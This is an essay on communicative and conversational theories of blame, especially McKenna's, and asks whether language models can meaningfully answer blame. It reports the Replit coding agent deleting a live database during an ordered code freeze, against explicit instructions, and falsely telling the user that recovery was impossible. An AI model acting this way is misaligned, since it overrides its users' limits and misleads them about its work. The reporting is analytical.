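# Communicative and Conversational Theories of Blame Applied to AI

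## Blame as a message that calls for a reply

According to communicative theories of blame, a family of views in moral philosophy, to blame people is to address a complaint to them that calls for understanding, an admission of fault and some kind of answer. Conversational theories belong to this family and model blame on the turns of a conversation. Philosophers developed these views for human beings, partly to explain why small children and people with severe mental disorders are wholly or partly exempt from blame. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now answer rebukes in fluent sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether these answers are the kind of reply that blame calls for.

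### The Replit case

An exchange of this kind drew wide press coverage in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent more than 100 hours building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a computer. Lemkin described what he wanted in ordinary English and left the programming to the agent, a practice known as "vibe coding". According to SaaStr, the community for software businesses that Lemkin founded, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and had given the instruction in capital letters eleven times.

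Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze. The agent's output confirmed that it had, listed the damage and the instructions it had violated, and continued, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." When Lemkin pressed for reasons, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when he asked it to score the catastrophe, it gave 95 out of 100. Gizmodo reported that the agent had already confessed a day or two earlier, describing its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive" and apologising for doing what Lemkin had told it not to do. It had also written an apology email at his request, in which he found further untruths.

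The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases and that every version was gone. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post saying that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that the company keeps backups and offers a one-click restore. He also said, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent seems to have overstated the loss in its confession as well. Fortune (2025) quotes a line about destroying "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been building for about nine days and recovered the data.

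Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, since Lemkin's project had used one database for both, and NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund and an inquiry. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore know the agent's side of the exchange mostly through the screenshots he chose to publish. The Stack also thought "production" was an overstatement for a project he had thrown together to test the tool. The false claim about recovery is better supported, because Lemkin's account and the company's agree on it.

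Lemkin's posts about Replit are in tension. He wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," and on the same day, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool." People do not usually feel betrayed by a tool or ask it whether it had permission.

### Resentment and the quality of will

P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher, described these two ways of regarding someone in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Philosophers had long argued over whether anyone could be responsible if earlier causes settle everything people do. Strawson turned instead to how people respond to one another in ordinary life. He called responses such as resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings, indignation, guilt and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the *quality of will* in an action, meaning the regard, disregard or ill will toward others that the action shows. A man who treads on your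 hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you would have reason to resent only the second.

Resentment responds to a wrong done to oneself, indignation to a wrong done to someone else, and guilt to a wrong one has done. All three rest on an expectation of reasonable good will, which varies with the relationship, so people expect more of a spouse than of a stranger. Strawson contrasted this involvement with what he called the *objective attitude*, in which one person sees another as something to manage, treat, train or guard against. Someone who takes this attitude can feel frustration or disappointment, but not resentment. Lemkin took the objective attitude when he wrote about tools and their flaws, but left it when he accused the agent of lying.

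Strawson also distinguished two kinds of consideration that make people drop their resentment. An *excuse* concerns a particular act. If someone did not know, slipped or was pushed, the act did not show the disregard it seemed to show. Others may still resent that person on another occasion, since "we excuse the action but not the agent", as an Open University study guide to the essay puts it. An *exemption* concerns the agent. Someone may fall outside the practice of blame for a time, for instance under extreme strain, or for as long as a condition lasts. The guide gives a child and an addict as examples. Strawson used the distinction to answer the worry about causes. Even if earlier causes settle everything, it does not follow that everyone always acts by accident, or that everyone is immature or disturbed, so people would have neither a universal excuse nor a universal exemption.

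The distinction matters for what people said about the Replit agent. Masad's remark about the missing documents has the form of an excuse, since it attributes the false claim about recovery to ignorance rather than deceit. But an excuse makes sense only where blame is possible. If the agent is exempt, as a thermostat is, the missing documents are a defect in a product, and only the people who built it need an excuse.

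### From feeling to address

Strawson gave examples of exempt people but did not say exactly which capacities they lack. In 1987 the American philosopher Gary Watson proposed an answer that shaped much of the later debate. He called the reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication", in a passage that *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, by Wang, takes as its starting point. Watson holds that the most direct way to express resentment is to address the other person with a complaint and a demand. A young child may be unable to grasp the complaint, so resentment toward the child loses its point as *moral address*, a demand directed at someone who can understand and answer it. Later philosophers turned Watson's remark into the *communication argument*, which holds that blame aims at communication, so only beings capable of *uptake* are responsible agents. Uptake is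 the response the blamer seeks, which consists of understanding the complaint, acknowledging fault and, on some views, feeling guilt.

People often blame others without telling them, as when they resent the dead or an employer they dare not confront. Wang therefore distinguishes private blame, a negative emotion such as resentment or indignation, from public blame, outward behaviour such as complaint or condemnation that expresses the emotion. Philosophers disagree about which explains the other. Michael McKenna treats public blame as more basic, while Julia Driver and Leonhard Menges have argued that private blame is.

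Unvoiced blame is an odd kind of message, so much depends on what a theorist means by saying that blame "aims" at communication. Wang distinguishes three meanings. The claim may be that people who blame typically intend to communicate a demand, which fits badly with silent resentment. It may be that the function of blaming is to communicate with wrongdoers, whether or not a given blamer intends to. Or it may be a norm, that blame is appropriate only toward those who can take the role of the person addressed. A user who swears at a chatbot and closes the window doesn't intend to start an exchange, but on the normative reading the outburst is still inappropriate if the program could never have taken part in one.

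Lemkin's blame was public, and he expressed it in two places. In the chat window he addressed the agent, which responded with admissions and apologies. On X he addressed his readers, including Masad, who replied with an apology and changes to the product. Because "Replit" is the name of both the company and the program, it is unclear which he meant when he vowed never to trust Replit again.

### Three questions to keep apart

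An exchange like this raises three questions. The first is blameworthiness, or whether the system is a fitting target of blame at all. The second is participation, or whether the system can understand a complaint and answer it, and so take part in what blame starts. The third is practical, whether blaming the system does any good. Writers on the Replit case often settled all three together. For example, *Do not yell at the language model*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, concludes that there is no sentient creature there to judge, that the model cannot feel bad, and that forcing it to admit mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The first bears on blameworthiness, the second on participation, at least for those who think uptake must be felt, and the third on usefulness.

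Watson's remark about children already separates the usefulness of blame from blameworthiness. He grants that expressing resentment toward a child often has desirable effects, but holds that the child is still exempt. Neil Levy makes a related point about adults in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, where he allows that the consequences might justify someone in expressing an attitude that it is not justified to have. Blame can also be deserved but not useful, as when a person who thoroughly deserves it only grows more stubborn on receiving it.

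Stephen Darwall, another communicative theorist, states the principle more strictly. He argues that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible, and that what matters is whether the conduct was culpable and whether the blamer has the authority to call the person to account. Darwall credits this idea to Strawson, but Miller, in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, denies that Strawson held it. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as an avowed consequentialist who defended the practice of holding people responsible partly by its results. Whichever reading is right, someone may defend a whole practice by its benefits and still say that a particular target falls outside it. So even if scolding a coding agent improved its code, that alone would not make the agent blameworthy.

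Whether scolding improves the code is an empirical question, but commentary on the Replit case offers more opinion than measurement. Goedecke argues, without citing a test, that a model continues the conversation in front of it, so a transcript full of admitted blunders makes another blunder a more natural continuation. He recommends correcting the error briskly or starting over. In an aside in The Stack, an editor disagrees, also without citing a test, and says that chastising a model like a wayward employee sometimes works.

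Participation is harder to judge, because all the outward signs of it are present. The Replit agent's output contained an admission, an itemised list of violated instructions, a statement of the harm and an apology. The same response from a human offender would go a long way toward satisfying most people. The neutral term for output of this form is *apparent uptake*, which leaves open whether the system meets the conditions for uptake proper. Whether it does depends on which conditions the theory sets and on what the system can do, given how it works.

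### How a language model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. To produce a reply, it predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first stage, an automatic procedure changes the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous quantity of written text. That text includes apologies, excuses and quarrels, so the model learns how people write them. A model at this stage will continue almost any text in almost any manner. In *post-training*, developers then use examples and human or automated ratings to push the weights toward the replies of a helpful assistant. The familiar polite and accommodating manner comes largely from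 this stage.

After deployment, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and a rebuke does not change them. In a conversation, the model works from its *context*, the text that the software passes to it each time, which usually holds the company's standing instructions and the exchange so far. Lemkin's complaints could therefore affect later replies in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without them unless the software has saved notes and inserts them. The context also has a maximum length, and software may drop or condense older material when it fills up. With an agent, the software runs the commands that the model writes, adds the results to the context, and calls the model again in a loop. Lemkin's eleven warnings were text in that context. They made some outputs less likely, but nothing in the software enforced them, and SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture had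 no way to impose a freeze. Developers can later choose to train a new version on records of past conversations.

The organisation that trains a model (the *developer*) is often not the one that offers it to users (the *deployer*). Here the deployer was Replit, and according to The Stack, the underlying models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, developed by Anthropic.

### Where the theories part

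Philosophers take four positions on such a case. McKenna sees wrongdoing, blame and the wrongdoer's response as successive stages of something like a conversation. Watson, Darwall and others see blame as a demand, but disagree about whether the wrongdoer need only understand it or must also feel its force. Defenders of protest accounts hold that blame is a protest against a wrong, whether or not the wrongdoer can reply. Others would direct blame for an AI system's actions at its developers and deployers.

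These positions differ on five questions when applied to language models. The first two are whether a model's conduct expresses any attitude toward the people it affects, and whether uptake has to be felt. The third is whether a model's apology reflects a real fault, given the tendency to please users that researchers call *sycophancy*. The last two are whether a model can explain what it did and act differently afterwards, and whether blaming the machine lets the people behind it escape blame.

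## McKenna's conversational theory of responsibility

Michael McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, developed Watson's remark about blame as communication into a full theory in his 2012 book *Conversation and Responsibility*. He compares the sequence of a wrong, the blame for it and the wrongdoer's response to turns in a conversation. A man who steals a bicycle says nothing, but the theft shows how little regard he has for its owner, and the owner responds to that with anger.

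McKenna accepts Strawson's view that responsibility has to be understood through the practice of holding people responsible, and that people do this through reactive attitudes, as Paul Russell explains in his review, *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility* (2017). But he rejects the idea that holding people responsible is more basic than their being responsible. R. Jay Wallace defends a version of that idea, on which people are responsible because it would be appropriate to hold them responsible. At the other extreme, Michael Zimmerman compares blameworthiness to a debit in a person's ledger, which is there whether or not anyone blames them. McKenna thinks neither being responsible nor holding responsible is more basic. Whether blame is appropriate depends on facts about the wrongdoer, above all the quality of her will, but those facts include whether she understands the practice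 of blaming. So people's anger at a coding agent would not make it responsible, and neither would an inner state unrelated to taking part in the practice.

### The three stages

In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, McKenna (2019) repeats an example from the book. Two friends, Daphne and Leslie, meet for coffee, and Leslie makes a remark about Hispanics that Daphne takes to be racist. Daphne normally invites Leslie to lunch with a mutual friend who is Hispanic, but this time she doesn't.

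Leslie's remark is the *moral contribution*. To make one, she has to act with some regard, or lack of regard, for other people, and be able to see that others may read her conduct as a sign of it. At this stage the remark only suggests that she is blameworthy, because Daphne may have misheard it or missed an irony.

Daphne makes the move McKenna calls *moral address*, the stage at which blame occurs, when she withholds the invitation. She has to interpret the remark, judge that it showed a lack of regard, and express her indignation in a form Leslie can recognise. She need not say anything, because the two usually have lunch together and leaving Leslie out conveys something that the same silence from a stranger would not. Leslie has to be able to connect the missing invitation with what she said.

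Leslie's answer is the *moral account*. She may apologise, offer an excuse, try to justify the remark or defiantly admit that she meant it. Even defiance continues the exchange, because it responds to the complaint. To give any of these answers, she has to understand Daphne's complaint and be able to consider her own conduct in light of it. Russell notes that an inability at any stage makes the dialogue impossible. Any punishment normally comes after the account and responds to it as well as to the wrong. McKenna compares this to how courts separate conviction from sentencing.

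The Replit exchange had the outward form of all three stages, which leaves open whether a language model can really complete the last one.

### Agent meaning

A speaker can mean something different from what her words mean. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may mean that the listener should shut the window. Philosophers call this *speaker meaning*, and McKenna models *agent meaning* on it. Agent meaning is what an action conveys about the quality of will with which the agent acted. An act without words has only agent meaning, but Leslie's remark to Daphne has both. Its speaker meaning is what she was telling Daphne, and its agent meaning is what she showed about her regard for Hispanic people by making it.

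For McKenna, an agent shows the quality of her will in her reasons, her immediate intention, her attitudes toward the people affected and the wider plans that the act serves. Her beliefs at the time also count. Two acts that look alike can therefore have different agent meanings, as when one person misses a friend's funeral because he forgot and another misses it out of spite.

A speaker normally wants her listeners to understand what she means, but a wrongdoer often does not. An employee who quietly steals from a colleague hopes that nobody will find out. McKenna therefore requires certain abilities rather than an intention to communicate. The agent must know that others may take her conduct as a sign of how she regards them, understand how a given act could look to them, and be able to adjust what she does. In a passage that Nathan Stout quotes in *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism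 Spectrum Disorder*, McKenna adds that these considerations need not influence her intentions, or even occur to her when she acts. Her actions have meaning "merely by virtue of her being such an agent". An act can therefore look insulting without having agent meaning, as when a toddler repeats a slur. Similarly, hostile output from a language model does not show whether its conduct has agent meaning.

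The meaning of an act also depends on a shared practice of interpretation. Argetsinger (2023), in *The Epistemology of Moral Responsibility*, quotes McKenna's view that a moral community attaches significance to certain types of action, and that competent members act under the pressure of knowing this. Failing to return a greeting is a slight only in some places, and someone who knows the local custom can use it to snub a neighbour. People who blame rely on the same conventions, as Daphne did. But the meaning of an act still depends on the agent's will. McKenna holds that a blaming response can miss an act's actual meaning, so if Daphne misread Leslie, the mistake is Daphne's.

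In later work on social power, McKenna is less comfortable with these conventions. He argues that people with social authority can make their own interpretation settle what an act means, and that common ways of interpreting conduct have built-in biases. A disadvantaged person who acts with good will can then come across as hostile. He concludes that existing practices of holding people responsible are, at the least, morally dubious. Argetsinger thinks he should go further, because he writes that the quality of an agent's will is "revealed" in her reasons and intentions but does not explain how other people find out what those are. This complaint is fair, because a theory that bases responsibility on the quality of someone's will should say something about the evidence for it.

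### Why a responsible agent must be able to blame

On McKenna's theory, only someone who can hold others responsible can be responsible herself. He begins with what Russell called *moral sense*, the ability to feel and understand reactive attitudes. McKenna argues that a person without it would lose access to what Darwall calls *second-personal reasons*, which depend on one person's authority to make a demand of another. Suppose a passenger is standing on a woman's foot. Her pain gives him a reason to move, and any bystander could point it out. Her demand that he move gives him another reason, which depends on her authority to make the demand and his accountability to her. People who blame express demands of this kind, and an agent who could not treat them as reasons that apply to her would miss much of what others ask of her.

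McKenna also uses the comparison with speech to argue that acting as a responsible agent and holding others responsible depend on each other. A competent speaker knows roughly how listeners will take her words, and she could not know this if she were unable to interpret speech herself. Similarly, an agent who had no idea what it is to resent something would not fully appreciate what she was doing when she gave others cause for resentment. On McKenna's account, exempt people lack the ability to take part in the practice of holding people responsible, whether by blaming or by being blamed.

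Both arguments make it plausible that a responsible agent has to grasp demands and see why an act would offend. It is less clear that she also has to be capable of resentment, since a person of very mild temper might recognise every demand and act on it without ever getting angry. This hardly matters for human adults, most of whom have both abilities, but it would matter a good deal for a machine that had only one of them.

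### Fitting replies and deserved harm

McKenna uses the conversational model to explain what makes a particular instance of blame appropriate. Blame is fitting when it responds intelligibly to the agent meaning of the act, just as a good reply in conversation responds to what the other person meant. Excuses work by showing that the blamer replied to something the agent had not "said". If Leslie was quoting the remark to mock it, Daphne's coldness is a response to an attitude Leslie never had. Blame should also be severe enough to convey the blamer's disapproval and hurt, but its severity need not match the harm the wrongdoer caused.

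Blame hurts, however, and McKenna doesn't think a fitting reply is justified merely because it is fitting. He identifies three harms that a person is liable to suffer from *directed blame*, which is blame expressed openly to the person blamed. Others withdraw from her or change how they deal with her, which impedes her normal social life. Their demands for an apology or explanation interfere with her freedom to live as she pleases. The experience is also emotionally taxing. These harms have an upper limit, whereas punishment can extend to confinement and physical harm. McKenna also holds that punishment involves an intention to harm, while a person who blames may know that it will hurt and still aim only to engage the other person or make a demand.

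The fact that blame is an intelligible reply to a wrongdoer does not justify hurting her with it, so McKenna concedes that his theory needs a further justification from outside. He thinks that several would do, including considerations of fairness, and he develops one based on *basic desert*. In this sense, a person deserves blame simply because of how she acted, for instance because she knowingly and freely did wrong, and not because blaming her has good effects or follows from principles that people would agree to. In his final formulation, the limited harms that a blameworthy person suffers in being blamed are good in themselves, which gives others a reason to blame her. This reason favours blame without requiring it, because a duty to blame would be too demanding, especially for victims.

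He had first tried calling this good "intrinsic", but gave up the word because the value of blame depends on its surroundings, including the earlier wrong and the practices that give a response its meaning. A thing can depend on its surroundings for its value without being a mere means. A rare flower would be less precious if flowers of its kind were common, but nobody values it as a tool. McKenna points to three goods in blame:

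- The harms only reach a wrongdoer who is committed to belonging to the moral community, so her being open to them expresses that commitment.
- The blamer shows a commitment to morality.
- The exchange between them is part of an activity that aims to sustain the bonds of the community.

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about basic desert, replied that goods like these make blame a means to something else, just as the pain of a vaccination serves health but is no part of being healthy. Dana Nelkin granted that the wrongdoer's caring about others is good in itself, and that the hurt may be bound up with it, but denied that this makes the hurt good. McKenna answers both with the example of grief. A person who felt no pain at her mother's death would have an impoverished life, and he thinks that the pain and the love form a whole whose value cannot be divided between them. The example suggests that a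 wrongdoer's own pain at what she has done can be part of something good. But grief comes from the loss itself, and nobody sets out to cause it, so the example gives less reason to think that other people should cause such pain. McKenna does not claim to have shown that anyone deserves blame in this sense, since that also depends on whether people have free will.

### Guilt and self-blame

Some philosophers have recently argued that wrongdoers fundamentally deserve to feel guilty or to blame themselves. If they are right, other people's blame matters less, and the exchange at the centre of McKenna's theory looks secondary. In *Guilt and Self-Blame within a Conversational Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2022), McKenna responds that guilt and self-blame cannot be the basis of responsibility, though they are fitting responses to blame from others or from oneself. He adds that a person can blame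 herself without feeling guilty, or feel guilty without blaming herself, as some accident survivors do when they know they did nothing wrong.

Guilt has a larger role in McKenna's 2024 book, *Responsibility and Desert*. In a 2025 post about the book for the blog Page 99 Test, he writes that justified punishment aims to elicit appropriate guilt from the criminal. According to Adam Piovarchy's review of *Responsibility and Desert*, McKenna now gives blame the same aim, and a wrongdoer who already feels guilty often gives others reason to temper their blame. This goes beyond his 2019 statement that blame need only aim to converse or make a demand. It is also in slight tension with his claim that blame involves no intention to harm, because guilt is painful. He could answer that the blamer wants the wrongdoer to recognise what she did and merely accepts that the recognition will hurt. Either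 way, on the later version, blame could not fully achieve its aim with a being that could answer every complaint but never feel guilt.

### Private blame and other audiences

Driver (2016) argues in *Private Blame* that people sometimes blame without intending to enter into any exchange, and that McKenna's model cannot adequately account for this. According to Botting's *A dialectical model of moral address*, McKenna treats directed blame as the paradigm and holds that his claims apply to other cases to the extent that they resemble it. McKenna does not offer a definition that covers every case of blame. For blame of the absent or the dead, he asks how the blamer would respond to the wrongdoer if they were face to face and the blamer could change how they dealt with each other.

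This works well for a daughter who resents her dead father and would have a great deal to say to him. It works less well for someone who would say nothing to the wrongdoer even if he were present and she had nothing to fear, and who would go on treating him as before. She still seems to blame him. Russell suggests a simpler treatment that separates the justification of blame from the justification of expressing it. A person's resentment may be entirely justified even if her way of voicing it ruins any chance of constructive dialogue, and Russell thinks that McKenna's model conflates the two questions. Separating them explains how a person can justifiably blame the dead, since blame can be justified when there is nobody to address. Botting prefers to replace the emotion with a commitment, so that a person could blame without feeling resentment.

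Russell also doubts that the wrongdoer is the main audience for blame. Victims of serious wrongs may find dialogue with the wrongdoer pointless or repugnant, and may speak out so that other people will affirm the norm he broke. Lemkin's posts on X had this kind of audience and drew a response from Masad that no message to the agent could have drawn directly. McKenna partly accommodates this view in a note to his 2016 reply to Driver and two other critics, where he allows that blame may sometimes have a point as moral protest, which signals the blamer's moral status and demands to others.

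Two of Russell's remaining criticisms bear on machines, though he does not mention them. He complains that McKenna, who tries to stay neutral about free will, says little about sceptical arguments from luck, from a person's history and from the ultimate source of her character. Those arguments would be especially pressing for a system whose dispositions a company had deliberately trained into it. Russell also thinks that language may be more than an analogy for responsibility, because people use their linguistic abilities to interpret norms and tell one reactive attitude from another. If so, command of language would be part of what it takes to be responsible, but it would not be sufficient.

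### The autism objection

Stout argues that McKenna's conditions count too many agents as responsible. He imagines Martin, who has learned by observation which acts draw which reactions and can respond to others in the expected ways, but cannot grasp many of the considerations behind the norms. Stout thinks that Martin can carry on the whole moral exchange and still not be fully responsible. He compares Martin to a speaker who gets by in a foreign language with whole sentences that she cannot break down into parts, and compares her case to John Searle's "Chinese room", an argument that a computer program could handle symbols correctly without understanding them.

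Stout then argues that some autistic people are in a comparable position. In the studies he cites, autistic participants reacted emotionally to other people's distress and distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, even when an authority had permitted the act. But they had difficulty working out what others were thinking and often judged accidental harms as harshly as intended ones. His example is Adam, who has strong emotions that he struggles to identify and has learned rules that let him manage social life. Stout maintains that Adam meets McKenna's requirements. Adam can identify his resentment by working out which public response a situation calls for, since McKenna holds that people understand their private emotions through their public expression. Stout concludes that McKenna must count Adam as fully responsible, and that this is the wrong verdict.

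McKenna and David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, put a dilemma to Stout in comments on drafts. Either Adam lacks the abilities that the theory demands, or he has them and is a responsible agent whose autism sometimes excuses him. Stout's attempt to place Adam between the two is not convincing. McKenna says that grasping the public expression makes an emotion intelligible as resentment, but it does not follow that anyone who can work out the right expression thereby feels resentment. The verdict on Adam is also doubtful, because someone who recognises wrongs and is moved by other people's distress looks like a responsible person who will sometimes misjudge others, and McKenna allows that responsibility comes in degrees.

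Martin is the harder case, but McKenna has an answer to it too. His theory requires an agent to treat other people's demands as reasons that apply to her, while Martin treats them as cues. But an observer watching Martin might be unable to tell the difference. The same difficulty would arise with a machine that had learned the moves of a moral exchange from other people's conversations.

### Conditions for any candidate

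A human being or a machine would have to meet these conditions to be a responsible agent on McKenna's theory:

1. It has enough control over what it does, and enough knowledge of what it is doing.
2. It acts with some quality of will, so that its conduct can show regard or disregard for others.
3. It can appreciate how members of a moral community could interpret its conduct, and can adjust its conduct in response.
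4. It can hold others responsible, which involves feeling and understanding reactive attitudes, and it can treat other people's demands as reasons that apply to it.
5. It can recognise blame as a response to what it did, and can reply with an account of its conduct.

To deserve blame, a candidate must also have interests that blame can harm. The harms that McKenna describes are setbacks to a social life, a personal life and emotional stability, and they affect only someone who cares about belonging to the moral community. A candidate without such interests could still receive a complaint, but it could not suffer the harms that McKenna thinks a blameworthy person deserves.

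## Blame as a demand the wrongdoer must understand and feel

McKenna models blame on a reply in a conversation, while other communicative theorists, including Watson and Darwall, model it on a demand. It makes little sense to demand something of someone who could never provide it, so these theorists work out who is open to blame by asking what blame demands and who can provide it. Watson thinks blame demands that the wrongdoer understand a claim on his good will, and Darwall thinks it demands that he recognise another person's authority. Others think it demands that he feel guilt or share the feelings of the person he hurt.

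### The communication argument step by step

Coleen Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the communication argument most explicitly. She uses it to settle a dispute about what responsible agents must be capable of. Some philosophers think that *rational competence*, an ability to respond to reasons in general, is enough. Others also require *moral competence*, which includes appreciating the force of moral considerations. Psychopaths are the usual test case, because most philosophers credit them with rational competence but not with moral competence. The argument runs as follows:

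1. A morally responsible agent is a suitable candidate for the role of target of blame.
2. Blame is a form of communication with a particular addressee, the wrongdoer.
3. A suitable target of blame must therefore be a suitable addressee of it.
4. A suitable addressee must have the capacities that uptake of this kind of communication requires.
5. Uptake of blame is sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt that the wrongdoer expresses in apology and amends.
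6. Only someone with moral competence can feel guilt.
7. Morally responsible agents must therefore have moral competence.

Someone can be a suitable candidate for blame without being blameworthy. An innocent adult is a suitable candidate, but on this argument a psychopath is not. To illustrate the claim that blame has a particular addressee, Macnamara compares it to a parent's demand that her children clean their rooms. If the grandmother overhears and cleans them instead, the parent has not got what she asked for. Blame may also have a wider audience, as an open letter does, but it is still addressed to the wrongdoer.

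The argument that an addressee of blame must have certain capacities rests on a general idea about roles. A man who cannot make a promise cannot be a groom, because promising is part of what grooms do. Similarly, on this argument, someone who cannot acknowledge fault cannot be the addressee of blame. The comparison favours this conclusion because a groom has to do something. An heir can inherit without doing anything, and a critic could say that the target of blame is more like an heir. Macnamara admits that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and she offers only the beginnings of one.

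She argues that blaming a being incapable of uptake is a mistake about what kind of being it is, and that the lack of any response is only a sign of this mistake. She compares it to an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who promises a donkey a carrot has gone wrong even if he means to hand it over, because a donkey is not the sort of creature to whom anyone can make a promise. Her objection is therefore not just that such blame is ineffective.

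This lets defenders of the argument treat hardened criminals differently from psychopaths, though neither group is likely to apologise. Watson observes that a Nazi or a Mafioso occasionally returns to a moral point of view, drawing on a concern for certain people or values that he never entirely lost. He thinks a psychopath has no such concern to draw on. On this view, the psychopath cannot be an addressee of blame, while the criminal is a poor one. The usefulness of this distinction depends on whether anyone can tell that a particular unrepentant killer still has the capacity to fill that role.

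### Understanding the demand and accepting its authority

Watson originally required only that the target of blame be able to understand a demand for reasonable regard. In a later essay on psychopaths, which Wang quotes, he describes the goal of blaming practices as "the prospect of codeliberation and reconciliation", meaning that the two sides reason together and make peace. This is a higher standard, since someone might fully understand a demand but have no interest in working anything out with the person who makes it.

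Watson himself raised a hard case for his view, the murderer Robert Harris. Harris shot two sixteen-year-olds after taking their car for a bank robbery, laughed about it, and was eating a victim's lunch fifteen minutes later. As Robert H. Wallace (2019) explains in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, Harris rejected the moral community so completely that people who addressed demands to him could expect only silence or contempt. If blame needs a partner in dialogue, he seems to be exempt from it, and extreme evil becomes a way to escape responsibility. McKenna replied that Harris must have understood the community's values to mock them, so he had the capacity to take part in the dialogue.

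Wallace agrees that Harris is blameworthy but thinks it can be appropriate to give up addressing him. He imagines a boy who keeps cheating at baseball and doesn't care when the others call him out. Eventually they stop penalising him and no longer let him play, without deciding that he is too young to know better. On this view, a person can remain blameworthy after others have reasonably stopped making demands of him. A defender of the communication argument can accept this, because the argument concerns the target's capacities and doesn't require anyone to keep addressing him.

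For Darwall, the target of blame must not only understand the demand but also be able to see it as legitimate, which means recognising the blamer's authority to make it. A bank clerk can understand and obey a robber's demand for money without thinking the robber is entitled to it. The target must also be able to "take moral demands as conclusive reasons for acting" and to hold herself responsible. In Darwall's view, the aim of resentment is acknowledgement from the wrongdoer rather than revenge, and the wrongdoer should also take responsibility, for instance by paying compensation.

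Wang notes that Darwall's wording sometimes describes a purpose of blame and sometimes a norm about whom to address. If winning respect is a purpose of blame, blaming a target who cannot give respect might still serve other purposes. But a norm against addressing such a target would forbid the blame, whatever else it achieved.

It is also uncertain whether Darwall requires any feeling. He expects guilt, but according to Macnamara, he thinks feeling guilty amounts to acknowledging that one has wrongfully injured someone. If guilt is only this acknowledgement, a person could meet his requirement without emotional pain. If guilt must also be painful, his theory, like Macnamara's, excludes anyone who could recognise a wrong but never feel bad about it.

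### Feeling what the victim feels

David Shoemaker made the emotional demand explicit in 2007. He accepts that the target of blame must be able to recognise second-personal reasons, but he holds that the blamer also urges the wrongdoer to feel something. The wrongdoer should first feel what the victim feels, and then feel guilt or remorse at having caused it, which the blamer expects will make him stop. Shoemaker compares this to asking, "can't you see how you've made me feel?" Knowing how the victim feels is not enough to meet this demand. A con man may read his victims' fear accurately, and even depend on doing so, without feeling what the blamer urges him to feel.

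Shoemaker calls the missing capacity *identifying empathy*. Someone who has it can feel what another person feels, in the way that person feels it. In his 2007 view, psychopaths cannot care about the demand others express in blaming them, so blaming them is "particularly pointless" and they are not morally responsible agents.

Macnamara's argument relies on what she takes to be common ground, that blame seeks sincere acknowledgement of fault, above all guilt. It does not depend on whether blame is a demand, an invitation or something else, though elsewhere she rejects the view that it is a demand. Just as a demand to fly can succeed only with someone who can fly, blame can succeed only with someone who can feel guilt. She thinks Watson, Darwall and Shoemaker are all committed to this requirement, whatever other capacities they emphasise.

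The common ground may be narrower than she needs, because philosophers can agree that a guilty apology is the best response to blame without agreeing that nothing less would count as uptake. In a footnote she notes that an opponent might say blame seeks some response that does not require moral competence, and at the end of the chapter she calls this one of the most promising remaining objections. She does not answer it because nobody had yet made it in print.

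Wallace's amendment moves in this direction. In his version the target must understand which emotional response is appropriate, for example that indignation calls for guilt and a wish to make amends, but need not feel guilty. He argues that people often know what they should feel without feeling it at the time. This is true but a weak objection to Macnamara, who requires only the capacity for guilt and can allow that guilt sometimes fails to appear. A stronger amendment would drop the capacity requirement too, so that a being could be a proper target of blame if it understood guilt without being able to feel it. Wallace's observation does not support that amendment, since the people he has in mind have usually felt guilty on other occasions.

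### How a silent feeling can be a message

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that blame itself is not a form of communication, though expressions of blame are. Watson's word "incipient" was meant to allow for unvoiced resentment, but Macnamara thinks it labels the problem without solving it. Her own solution starts from the fact that "communication" can mean either the act of communicating or the thing communicated. A "No Trespassing" sign that is still in the garage, for example, is already a message.

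On her account, a message represents the world in some way and has the function of getting a recipient to take up what it represents. Resentment represents someone as having done wrong. If the wrongdoer responds with guilt, he represents himself as having done wrong, and so takes up what the resentment represents.

She explains "function" with the *etiological* theory, on which a thing's function depends on its history. An effect is a function of a type of thing if past instances had that effect often enough, and if this partly explains why there are instances now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. A stapler used as a doorstop is still for fastening paper, because its history determines its function. So on this theory, a man who silently resents his brother and never wants to hear from him again still has an emotion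 whose function is to elicit his brother's acknowledgement.

Macnamara has to show that past resentment often led to guilt, and she begins with psychological research on faces. At least six emotions, including anger and fear, have characteristic facial expressions that tend to affect people who see them. Expressions of distress often evoke sympathy. A frightened face can frighten an onlooker, who thereby takes up the message that something nearby is dangerous. She concedes that there is no specific evidence that resentful or indignant faces produce guilt. Instead, she appeals to everyday experience, where people do seem to feel guilt when the blame is apt and they do not become defensive.

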